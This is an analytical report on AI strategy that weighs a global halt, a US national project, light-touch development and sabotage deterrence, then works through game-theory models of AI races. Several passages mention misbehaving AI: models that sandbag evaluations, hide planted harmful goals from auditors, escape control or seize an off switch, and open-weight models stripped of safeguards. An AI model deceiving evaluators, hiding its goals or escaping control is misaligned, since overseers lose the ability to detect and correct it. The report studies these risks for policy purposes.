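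Abuse is also hard to test for in advance, because an authority may behave well for years before someone exploits it. Reviewers can at least examine the design, including whether hackers or a misaligned AI system might take over the off switch and how much harm a false alarm would do. They should also ask how a halt ends, because officials with no answer could keep emergency powers indefinitely without breaking a rule. *Pacing the Frontier*, a research agenda on slowing AI progress that Clark summarises in *Import AI 473*, raises the question of how decision makers would distinguish a restriction that has served its purpose from one that has failed or become obsolete.

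### What would support a US national project

The American lead must cover both the safety work and the time it takes to turn better AI into power over rivals. A project that needs nine months for the first and six for the second would need a lead of more than 15 months. The lead would look long enough if Chinese developers repeatedly took longer than that to match American systems on tests they had not seen before, and too short if they caught up within a few months.

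Independent evaluators can compare released models, but developers may hold back their best systems or make them underperform on purpose. Tests of Chinese models therefore set a minimum for what China can do. Intelligence agencies would have to look for secret projects, smuggled chips and researchers who have stopped publishing. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that today's gap may also be a poor guide to the future one, since automated AI research could widen it rapidly.

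The project would also have to keep its secrets. A good test would give a government team the resources of a leading foreign intelligence service, including recruits inside the project, and a year to try to steal model weights and methods. The government and the developers would have to run this test together. Repeated failure by the team would be evidence of security. The absence of known thefts would be much weaker evidence, since a competent thief could go undetected. Barnett and Scher think that protecting methods is probably more neglected than protecting weights.

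Would anyone notice if the project were becoming dangerous? According to MIRI's *Research* page, evaluations can show that an AI system has at least a certain ability, but they cannot establish the limit of its abilities or reliably forecast what later systems will do. One partial remedy is a blind trial, in which one team trains some models to have hidden harmful goals and auditors try to find those goals without being told which models have them. If the auditors miss many, the project should not trust their reassurance about real systems. Success would be less conclusive, because a more capable system might hide its goals better than any model in the trial.

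Detection helps only if someone acts on it. Barnett and Scher suggest fire drills and simulated whistleblowing, which would show whether warnings reach people with the authority to stop the work. The strongest evidence that a project would act on a warning would be a real decision to abandon an important training run while a rival was close behind. Project staff would see such a decision first, so outsiders would need access to internal records.

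The hardest question is how a country would turn a lead in AI into control over other countries. Supporters of the project could name a specific capability, explain how it would overcome a rival's nuclear forces or persuade the rival to give in, and let hostile military experts look for countermeasures. If the experts found cheap ones, the case for the project would weaken considerably. Barnett and Scher mark this question with a star, partly because aiming at a specific capability might allow the project to stop short of superintelligence. Most of this work would be secret, and some of it could not start until the AI systems existed.

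### Seven ways to fail

The four questions above do not exhaust the risks. The table sets out the seven failures that Barnett and Scher list, with their examples, and adds early signs of trouble:

| Failure | Examples | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient lead | China overtakes the United States | Rivals match American systems within months |
| Spread of dangerous capabilities | Terrorists gain access to AI that helps make biological weapons | Thefts, leaks or very capable open releases |
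| War | Russia threatens nuclear war over an attempted intelligence explosion | Rivals attack data centres or put forces on alert |
| Hardware or software limits | The project needs more compute than the country owns | Each improvement costs far more than the last |
| Misalignment | Alignment is hard, or it is easy but the project rushes and fails anyway | Auditors miss planted faults, or leaders ignore real ones |
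| No decisive strategic advantage | Superintelligence cannot prevent nuclear retaliation | Experts find cheap countermeasures |
| Governance failure | Officials use AI to seize power, or fear of abuse stops leaders from using it | A few people gain control that nobody can overrule |

Each additional official who can veto the use of a superintelligent system makes a coup harder but paralysis more likely.

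Technical limits might also offer less protection than they seem to. Clark summarises an analysis by the researcher Toby Ord, who expects the time needed to train each new generation of models to limit self-improvement. But Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would still produce, each year, the progress humans alone would make in a decade. An intelligence explosion could therefore fall well short of its supporters' hopes and still be dangerous.

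The number of obstacles matters even if the project handles each one well. If it has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each of the seven failures, and these chances are independent, its chance of avoiding all seven is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent. At 80 per cent each, as in the earlier example, it is 21 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance overall, the project would need about 98.5 per cent at every step.

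The result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. With a 0.9 chance of success at each of the seven steps, the true chance that the project succeeds could lie anywhere between 30 and 90 per cent. If all seven failures always occurred together, the project would succeed 90 per cent of the time. If no two ever coincided, each would occur in a different 10 per cent of cases, and the project would succeed only 30 per cent of the time.

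Shared causes tend to raise the overall chance of success. Suppose the American lead is equally likely to be long or short, and the project avoids each failure with probability 0.98 if the lead is long and 0.82 if it is short. The average is still 0.9, but the overall chance of success rises from 48 to about 56 per cent, because a long lead improves the odds of avoiding all the failures at once.

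Other links lower it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that motivate a race also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage, rivals have more reason to fight before somebody gets it. For a simplified example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible. The project has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding war if it is, and a 95 per cent chance if it isn't. The average is 77.5 per cent, so treating the two questions as independent would put the chance of gaining the advantage without a war at 39 per cent. The correct figure is 30 per cent, because the advantage exists only in the case where war is more likely.

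The same calculation applies to a halt. If each of its four conditions has an independent probability of 0.9, all four hold 66 per cent of the time, or 41 per cent if each probability is 0.8. The halt looks better than the national project mainly because fewer conditions are listed for it. A critic could reasonably add that enough other countries must join, that the agreement must survive elections, and that researchers must eventually learn to make advanced AI safe. With seven conditions at 0.9 each, the halt would have the same 48 per cent chance as the national project.

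An agreement would also have to last. If it has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each year, it has about a 67 per cent chance of surviving 20 years and a 55 per cent chance of surviving 30.

The conditions for a halt also depend on one another. Reliable detection would make states more willing to sign. A rapid fall in the compute needed for dangerous AI would weaken several conditions at once. Inspectors would have to look for much smaller projects, governments would trust the agreement less and be less willing to sign, and monitoring might have to extend to ordinary computers, where it is easier to abuse. The trend in compute requirements is therefore particularly valuable to measure.

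These sums cannot rank the two strategies on their own, because they leave out what happens after a failure. If negotiations for a halt collapse, the world may return to the present competition. If a secret project breaks a halt, the country that cheated could be ahead of everyone else. The failures of a national project range as widely, from wasted money to an uncontrollable system.

### What would support light-touch development

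Defensive technology has to keep pace in every field where an attack could be catastrophic, so the weakest field matters most. Strong cyber defences would not stop an engineered pandemic. Barnett and Scher add that deterrence fails against people who are willing to die, so protection is the only option against them.

A useful measure is how long defenders take to respond compared with how long attackers take to gain a new capability. If an ability appears first in closely guarded models and reaches open-weight models a year later, defenders have about a year to prepare. A series of such cases in which protection was widely in place within the year would support the strategy. A single field where protection takes a decade would count heavily against it. Health agencies, security firms and companies that make DNA to order could gather this evidence by testing their own defences. For instance,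 a tester could order disguised fragments of a dangerous virus to see whether the supplier's screening catches them.

Developers might also slow the attackers by building open-weight models whose safeguards survive tampering. Removing safeguards from current models appears to have become routine. The startup 10a Labs, whose work Clark reports, found 3,471 collections of model files on Hugging Face from which users had stripped the safeguards. Most of the activity concerned chatbots rather than weapons, so the count is weak evidence about catastrophic harm.

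Light-touch development also requires some restraint among companies. Barnett and Scher list possible tools for this, including compulsory safety standards, government audits, a central allocation of compute, limits on the number of firms, and profit-sharing that reduces the loss from coming second. Antitrust law could hinder some voluntary agreements. The best evidence of restraint would be a company delaying a valuable system for safety reasons while its competitors did not rush to take its customers. If companies loosened their safety rules whenever a rival released a stronger model, that would be evidence against restraint.

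Public announcements are not enough to tell these cases apart, because a company may call a commercial delay a safety measure or put little effort into finding a dangerous capability that it would have to report. Regulators with access to internal records could check, and so could whistleblowers.

A third question is whether governments will keep their involvement in AI light-touch. Barnett and Scher predict that this approach cannot last. Their prediction would look weaker if governments could manage AI with weapons-related abilities through security rules and ordinary contracts, and would gain support if a government took over a leading company after such abilities were discovered. This test is the easiest for outsiders to check, because nationalisation is hard to hide.

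### What would support threats of sabotage

Deterrence by sabotage works only if rival projects are visible, vulnerable and slow enough for a threatened state to act in time. Intelligence agencies could test visibility by checking, each time a foreign developer reveals a major new system, what they knew about it while it was still in training. The more often they had accurate early warning, the stronger the case for the strategy. Even a good record might not last if developers moved into bunkers or learned to train across many small sites.

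For sabotage to keep working, the project has to remain vulnerable after the first attack. Suppose an attack sets a project back two months, but the victim repairs the weakness and the attacker needs six months to prepare another attack. The project still makes four months of progress in every six. Sabotage stops it completely only if each delay lasts at least as long as the preparation for the next attack. States could measure both periods by attacking copies of their own facilities. Barnett and Scher worry that workable methods of attack might eventually run out as each side strengthens its defences.

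The remaining question is whether leaders would carry out their threats and keep the consequences limited. Clear red lines, working emergency channels and a graded series of responses would be favourable signs. It would be a bad sign if a state did nothing when a rival crossed a declared red line, or if a minor cyberattack quickly led to military retaliation. Barnett and Scher note that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime, which makes it an uncertain guide to what leaders would do in peacetime.

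Governments would have to gather nearly all of this evidence, and publishing it could destroy the capabilities it describes. For example, if a state proved it could enter a rival's data centre, the rival would learn what to repair. Even a successful system of deterrence might therefore look unproven from outside, which is a problem because deterrence works only if the other side believes in it.

### Which disagreements evidence can settle

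Barnett and Scher list several disputed assumptions in their appendix, including the difficulty of alignment. Research could settle some of them over the next few years, but others may stay open until after governments have to decide.

| Assumption | What could test it | Likely to be clear in time? |
|---|---|---|
| States have the technical means to enforce a halt | Trials of monitoring equipment and inspections | Mostly, for the near term |
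| The American and Chinese governments will take advanced AI seriously | Budgets, new agencies, controls on companies | Yes |
| Defence will often fail against AI-enabled attacks | Tests in biology and cybersecurity | Partly, since some weapons do not exist yet |
| AI capable of catastrophe is years or decades away, not centuries | Measurements of current capabilities | Largely |
| AI will go from human-level to superhuman in under a decade | The pace of progress after AI takes over research | Perhaps only once it is under way |
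| Alignment is hard | Experiments on existing models | Probably not for superintelligence |
| A decisive strategic advantage is difficult but possible | Studies of specific military capabilities | Probably not |
| A bid for dominance could lead to war | Exercises and past crises | Probably not |
| States can agree on a lasting halt | Small reciprocal steps | Only the first stage |

Barnett and Scher also assume that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, which mostly follows from their view of alignment. Someone who expects alignment to be easy will care a great deal about whether the United States or China builds it first, and more research on the race itself is unlikely to change that.

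Alignment is the most important unresolved question and one of the hardest to test safely, because a conclusive experiment would require building the kind of system that people are worried about. Barnett and Scher suggest looking at easier versions of the problem. If developers cannot stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, they will probably struggle to give it more complicated safety properties. Success on the easier versions is weaker evidence, because a method that works on today's models may fail on a system that understands the test.

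An excellent study can also have no effect on the decision. For example, a minister might support a halt if the chance that alignment is very hard were above 30 per cent, and currently put that chance at 60 per cent. Research that lowered the estimate to 45 per cent would not change the minister's policy. Research on whether inspectors can detect violations might, if the minister's main doubt is that other countries would cheat. It therefore makes sense to ask decision makers which results would change their minds before funding a project, and to write down their answers before the results arrive.

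RAND comes closer to this approach in a paper on American strategy that Clark summarises. It identifies five uncertainties and connects each to a choice:

- If danger is close, the case for buying time and building defences becomes stronger.
- If people and advanced AI can coexist stably, building it becomes more attractive.
- If countries can restrain themselves, cooperative strategies become available.
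- If one country can gain and keep a decisive advantage, acting alone may be sensible.
- If governments can suppress other AI programmes, deterrence becomes possible.

These conditions make it clearer than most of MIRI's questions do what should follow from an answer, but they are still too broad to test directly. Testing "danger is close", for example, would require a list of capabilities and a date. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) also want to turn polarised arguments into concrete strategies, and agreeing on that list of capabilities would be a practical start.

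RAND responds to the uncertainty with a strategy called "Freedom of Action", which spends money now to keep several courses open. It includes better information about AI projects at home and abroad, technology for verifying possible agreements, and emergency plans. MIRI's off switch has a similar logic. But a government cannot keep every option open without weakening others. More chips and stronger secrecy would help the United States if it later chose to race, but would shorten breakout times and make foreign inspection harder if it later chose to stop.

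## Game-theory models of an AI race

Whether rival countries can restrain themselves is one of RAND's five uncertainties. One way to study this is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff model lists the players, the actions each can take, and a number (the payoff) for how good each combination of actions is for each player. Players choose whatever gives them the highest expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only its own action.

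### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give two countries a single choice. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace, or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets there first. The model has four quantities:

- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
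- B is the payoff to the other country, which adopts the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost of the catastrophic risk from hurried development. Both countries pay it if either one accelerates.

With the invented values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, a country that accelerates alone expects a payoff of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − c, or 76 − c. The table gives one country's payoff in each case, for a low and a high cost of risk.

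| What the countries do | Payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 76 − c | 66 | 51 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 44 − c | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 60 − c | 50 | 35 |

When c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets more by accelerating whether its rival holds back (66 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 34). Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50, although each would get 60 if both held back. When c is 25, the game is a coordination game. A country gets more by holding back if its rival holds back (60 against 51), but more by accelerating if its rival accelerates (35 against 19). The game therefore has two equilibria, and both countries prefer the one in which they hold back.

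The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game when c is larger than the left-hand side. The left-hand side is the extra chance of winning that comes from accelerating alone, multiplied by the gap between first and second place. Here it is 0.2 × 80, or 16.

Even a large harm from the risk (c) is not enough to stop the race, because once one country accelerates, both bear that harm whatever the other does. A country will hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In the example with c = 25, it must be more than 64 per cent (16/25) sure. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification even for countries that agree about the danger.

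A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds a similar switch in a model where building superintelligence at any pace is risky. If its rival pauses, a country can pause too, for a payoff of zero, or keep building and either win or cause a disaster. Pausing is better when the probability of disaster is above W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. The switch comes at 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, at 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad, and at 50 per cent if the two are equal. The harm from losing the race does not affect the switch, because nobody loses if both sides pause.

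One reader of the post objected that leaders may value winning very highly. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might think that building it quickly could let them live almost indefinitely, and so might keep racing at a risk that the country's citizens would reject.

### A race that lasts for years

Countries can revise their AI policies as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody develops AGI. The countries then collect the returns on their ordinary AI progress and choose again. These returns are C for each country if both keep to the baseline, D for each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If the countries commit to a fixed pace, mutual restraint is stable when

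[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

Restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. With c = 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, careful development must earn at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. At 50 per cent, the required difference rises to 6.

However, accelerating may well bring better products in the meantime, which makes F larger than C. A longer race can then undermine restraint that would have been stable in a single round. With c = 25 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, countries stop holding back if a country that accelerates alone earns more than 1 extra per round.

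The threat of retaliation can keep both countries at the baseline pace. Each could promise to stay at that pace until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. This can work if AGI is distant enough and C is larger than D, meaning that each country earns more per round when both stay at the baseline than when both accelerate. But a country can retaliate only if it notices that its rival has accelerated.

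Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root starts with the United States and China in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation would give the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which a breakthrough in AGI might produce), repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each addition makes the situation more competitive and less stable. A final extension adds risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation that build up over time, and only this one could create conditions for cooperation.

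In both RAND papers, a large shared danger can make cooperation rational. Their findings on repetition differ, which suggests that whether a longer contest is safer depends on what countries can gain, and do to each other, in each round.

### How much safety rivals give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams decide how much safety to sacrifice but cannot choose to stop. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI. That team's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

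The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At e = 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. There are n teams, and a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

If nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where μ is the importance of skill, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. A small cut in safety makes a team more likely to win, which matters more to a team that dislikes its rivals. But the cut also adds risk if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. These two effects balance at equilibrium. More rivals and more enmity both lower safety, and a greater role for skill raises it.

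The results below come from putting a maximum ability of 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information adds danger because it lets teams work out when recklessness is to their advantage. A team that knows it is weak would rarely win with full precautions, so it has little to lose by dropping them. When abilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader then sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, because any more caution would tempt the second team to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

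There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, making every team's ability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own ability, adding teams can also reduce the danger, because a weak team that took risks is then less likely to win.

This result sometimes worries people who want states to monitor each other's AI projects. But the teams in the model learn only about each other's ability, and they have no agreement to keep. A government has a reason to hold back if an inspector confirms that a rival has stopped training large models, but a reason to hurry if it learns that the rival is two months behind. Monitoring would probably reveal both kinds of information.

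Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Developers now follow one another's releases and test scores, so they are closer to the public case. The paper's more practical lessons, drawn from the other variables, are to build trust, share technology and merge projects, though it notes that secrecy about abilities could undermine trust.

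### Why a worse disaster may not deter

In ordinary investment theory, uncertainty is a reason to wait, because a firm that waits can avoid a rival's expensive mistake. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that waiting loses this advantage if one developer's mistake ruins everyone.

Tan uses V for the value of AGI to the country that deploys it first, I for the cost of the investment, and π for the probability that the system is aligned. D now stands for the damage that each country suffers if the system is not aligned. The first country takes all the benefits. Its expected payoff from deploying is

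πV − (1 − π)D − I.

If it waits and its rival deploys a system that is just as risky, it gets none of the benefits but suffers the same damage if the system fails:

−(1 − π)D.

The country is indifferent between the two when these payoffs are equal. The term −(1 − π)D is on both sides, so it cancels and leaves πV = I. Deploying first is therefore better than waiting whenever V is above

I/π.

This threshold does not depend on D, the severity of the disaster. A country that waits would still suffer the disaster, so a worse disaster does not make waiting more attractive.

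Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. The payoff from striking first has the same form, but V is now the value of winning, π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, and D is the damage from retaliation. If a country waits, deterrence holds, nobody attacks, and its payoff is zero. Setting πV − (1 − π)D − I equal to zero gives a threshold of

[I + (1 − π)D]/π.

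Here D remains, so a worse war makes a first strike less attractive.

Suppose that I is 10 and π is 0.8 in both cases:

| Value at which moving first pays | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI race | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Nuclear standoff | 37.5 | 262.5 |

If the prize is worth 20 and D is 100, moving first has an expected payoff of 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 for both a nuclear power and a country in the AI race. The nuclear power can get zero by waiting, so it waits. The country in the AI race expects −20 if it waits, so it deploys its system even though it expects to end up worse off. If D rises to 1,000, its expected payoff is −194 from deploying and −200 from waiting, so deploying is still better by 6.

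Tan's "suicide region" is the range of values for AGI in which deploying it has a negative expected payoff but waiting is worse. When the damage from a disaster, D, is 100, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5, and it widens as D increases. A planner who cared about both countries would count the damage twice and deploy only if AGI were worth more than 62.5.

Safety research shrinks the region. In the model, each extra period of research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If eight years of research give an 80 per cent chance of alignment, 16 years give a 96 per cent chance, and the region narrows to between about 10.4 and 14.6. But the race discourages countries from spending those extra years.

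The result is worse if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its system has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 per cent. With D = 100, its threshold falls from 12.5 to zero, so it would deploy first even if AGI had no economic value, to keep its rival from deploying first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the people most worried about a catastrophe may have the strongest reason to race.

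Tan therefore expects warning shots to change little, or even to speed up the race, unless they lead governments to change the payoffs. That may be too pessimistic even within the model, because an accident could also convince both countries that alignment is harder than they thought. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5 for both, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20.

### What happens if the rival might wait

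Tan's two standoffs differ because Tan assumes that a country that waits can expect its rival to wait too in the nuclear case, but expects its rival to deploy in the AI race. If a nuclear power were certain that an attack was coming, waiting would not protect it either.

A small extension of the model shows how much this matters. Let r be the probability that the rival also holds back if the first country waits. The threshold then becomes

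[I + r(1 − π)D]/π.

If r is 0, this is Tan's threshold for the AI race, and if r is 1, it is the nuclear threshold. The size of the disaster, D, affects the threshold unless the rival is certain to deploy (r = 0). With D = 1,000, even a 10 per cent chance that the rival would hold back raises the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5.

Countries in the suicide region therefore face something like a coordination game. Each will hurry to deploy if it is sure that the other will deploy, but has no reason to if it is sure that the other will wait. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

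A good reply in Tan's favor is that the value of AGI changes over time, and many people expect it to grow. Once it passes 37.5 in the example, deploying becomes attractive even against a rival that would have waited. Each country can foresee this and has a reason to deploy slightly before the other, which gives the other a reason to deploy earlier still. An agreement would have to remain credible as the temptation to deploy grew, so a promise to wait for a year or two might not be enough.

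### Which changes restore restraint

The table shows how each change affects the race in the example with D = 100. The rows on the rival's restraint use the extension above, and the rest follow from Tan's formulas.

| Change | Value at which deploying first pays |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| The disaster is ten times worse | 12.5 |
| More countries join, all exposed to the same disaster | 12.5 |
| The rival's system seems less safe (70 per cent) | 0 |
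| The rival has a 50 per cent chance of holding back | 25 |
| The rival is certain to hold back | 37.5 |
| The second country gets 40 per cent of the benefits | 62.5 |
| The first country pays an extra 200 if its system fails | 62.5 |

Sharing the benefits works because it reduces the fear of coming second. If the two countries split the benefits equally, neither gains an advantage by deploying first, whatever the benefits are worth. The RAND model gives a similar result. In the earlier example with c = 10, raising the second country's payoff from 20 to 70 cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 16 to 6. That is less than the cost of the risk, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game.

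The assumption that the winner takes all is important, but it may be wrong. A country that comes second might copy the winner's methods, buy access to its systems or adopt the technology more effectively. If the assumption is right, a promise to share is hard to believe, because nobody could punish a country with a decisive strategic advantage for breaking it. The promise would be more credible if the countries built the system jointly or if both had the means to run it.

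Liability has a similar weakness. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so Tan proposes that developers set money aside in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In the example, forfeiting 40 for every uncertified deployment would have the same effect as paying 200 only on failure. Tan concedes that no company or state could post enough collateral to cover global ruin, and considers the idea more useful for disasters that people survive. A government might also choose to forfeit the money to gain dominance.

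All the models except Armstrong and colleagues' have two main players, and Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies' choices. In practice, a government may sign an agreement that its companies resist or its successor abandons. Extra countries also make coordination harder, even though they leave Tan's threshold unchanged. Suppose a country needs to be 64 per cent sure that all its rivals will hold back, as in the RAND example. If it has five rivals and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is only 59 per cent.

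A further assumption is that both countries know the risks and agree about them. Suppose that one country in the RAND example puts the cost of risk at 10 and the other puts it at 25. The first accelerates whatever the other does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it accelerates too because it knows the first will, so one sceptical government is enough to start the race. Persuading that government of the danger could make restraint possible, but making only the other country more worried would change nothing.

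Verification helps by making each side more confident that the other is holding back, and by giving a cheater less time to build a lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the second effect. It sets the value of continued cooperation at 1 and assigns both sides a payoff of zero if the race ends in catastrophe. The temptation to cheat depends on the value of winning, the probability of catastrophe, and the chance that the first country to break the agreement wins.

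For example, suppose that winning the race is worth 2, keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing or catastrophe is worth zero. Suppose also that the probability of catastrophe in a race is 20 per cent. If inspectors detect violations quickly, a side that cheats has only about an even chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, so it does better to keep the agreement. If slow detection raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.44. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance of winning is above 62.5 per cent, so an inspection system can deter it without being perfect.

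According to Tan, the leader in a race can safely slow down if inspections show that its rival is years away from AGI. But Tan warns that late in the race, inspections showing that the leader is about to succeed may push the country behind to rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with shared benefits.

### What the models cannot show

A payoff model shows what rational players would do given certain payoffs and beliefs, but it cannot show what governments believe. In the RAND example, moving c from 10 to 25 changes the recommended policy. Nobody has measured c for the United States or China, or established how their leaders would weigh extinction against military victory. Leaders also don't always choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

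Evidence about what the players believe has to come from outside the models. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10 per cent or more, which is enough for mutual restraint if disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. But neither man decides American or Chinese policy. The post also cites a speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, though its author admits that outsiders find such remarks hard to interpret.

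## Strategic arguments for racing, sabotage threats and restraint

Strategists argue about the assumptions behind a payoff model: how much power superintelligence would bring, how dangerous it would be to hurry, and what a rival would do. Depending on their answers, they propose that a country race for a lead, agree with its rival to hold back, threaten to sabotage a project that goes too far, or prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough.

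### The case for a national lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and thinks China could still get there first. He argues that nuclear weapons would not protect the loser, because the winner could use swarms of tiny drones to find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He also warns that a dictatorship with this much power might never fall.

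Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead makes development safer. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the United States can "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. It could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes that a coalition of democracies take the lead in AI. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share its benefits with countries that support the coalition, which makes the plan more attractive to uncommitted countries. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance that democracies enjoyed when the Soviet Union collapsed. But Katzke and Futerman point out that such language gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security.

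In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei still held that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that the United States could not simply stop while China continued. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States could not simply stop, but objects that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Amodei also warns that AI could escape human control, and Bauschard asks why a system powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength would still obey the United States.

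Another argument for moving quickly is that a slowdown would also delay safety research, because researchers may learn most about alignment by studying very capable systems and eventually using them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, but they reject racing. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps worries about a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, and thinks a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competitors usually have reasons for secrecy.

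Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give an example of why a government might do it. In the example, the United States thinks its superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore believes that building superintelligence would halve the danger, even though the project could kill everyone.

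### From a lead to dominance

The country that wins a race to advanced AI may still be unable to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI capability as a series of numbered levels. The size of the gap between countries may matter more than reaching a particular level, so that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of racing tend to assume instead that, at some level, an AI system gives its owner power over everyone at lower levels.

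A large lead is hard to gain and keep. The country behind can train its models on the leader's outputs, steal the leader's model weights or, if desperate, attack the leader's AI project. On a scale of five security levels, where the fifth would stop a determined and well-resourced state, experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three in 2025. According to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three months, even while the United States was tightening its chip export controls.

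James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, doubts that even a large gap in AI capability would let a country defeat a nuclear power. A disarming attack would have to work the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. This is a good argument against expecting dominance from AI moderately better than people, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence, which might find methods nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to foresee such methods to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

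An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of weeks into an enormous gap before rivals could copy the leader's advances. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a faster explosion is also harder to control, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage. Racing therefore helps only within a fairly narrow range of speeds, where progress is fast enough to leave rivals behind but slow enough for people to control.

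### How a race could defeat itself

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring military dominance, and that states understand this and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions. If both are true, rivals have a reason to attack an American project before it is finished.

The United States could avoid this in only three ways. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to hurry. It might keep the project secret, but its power use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety.

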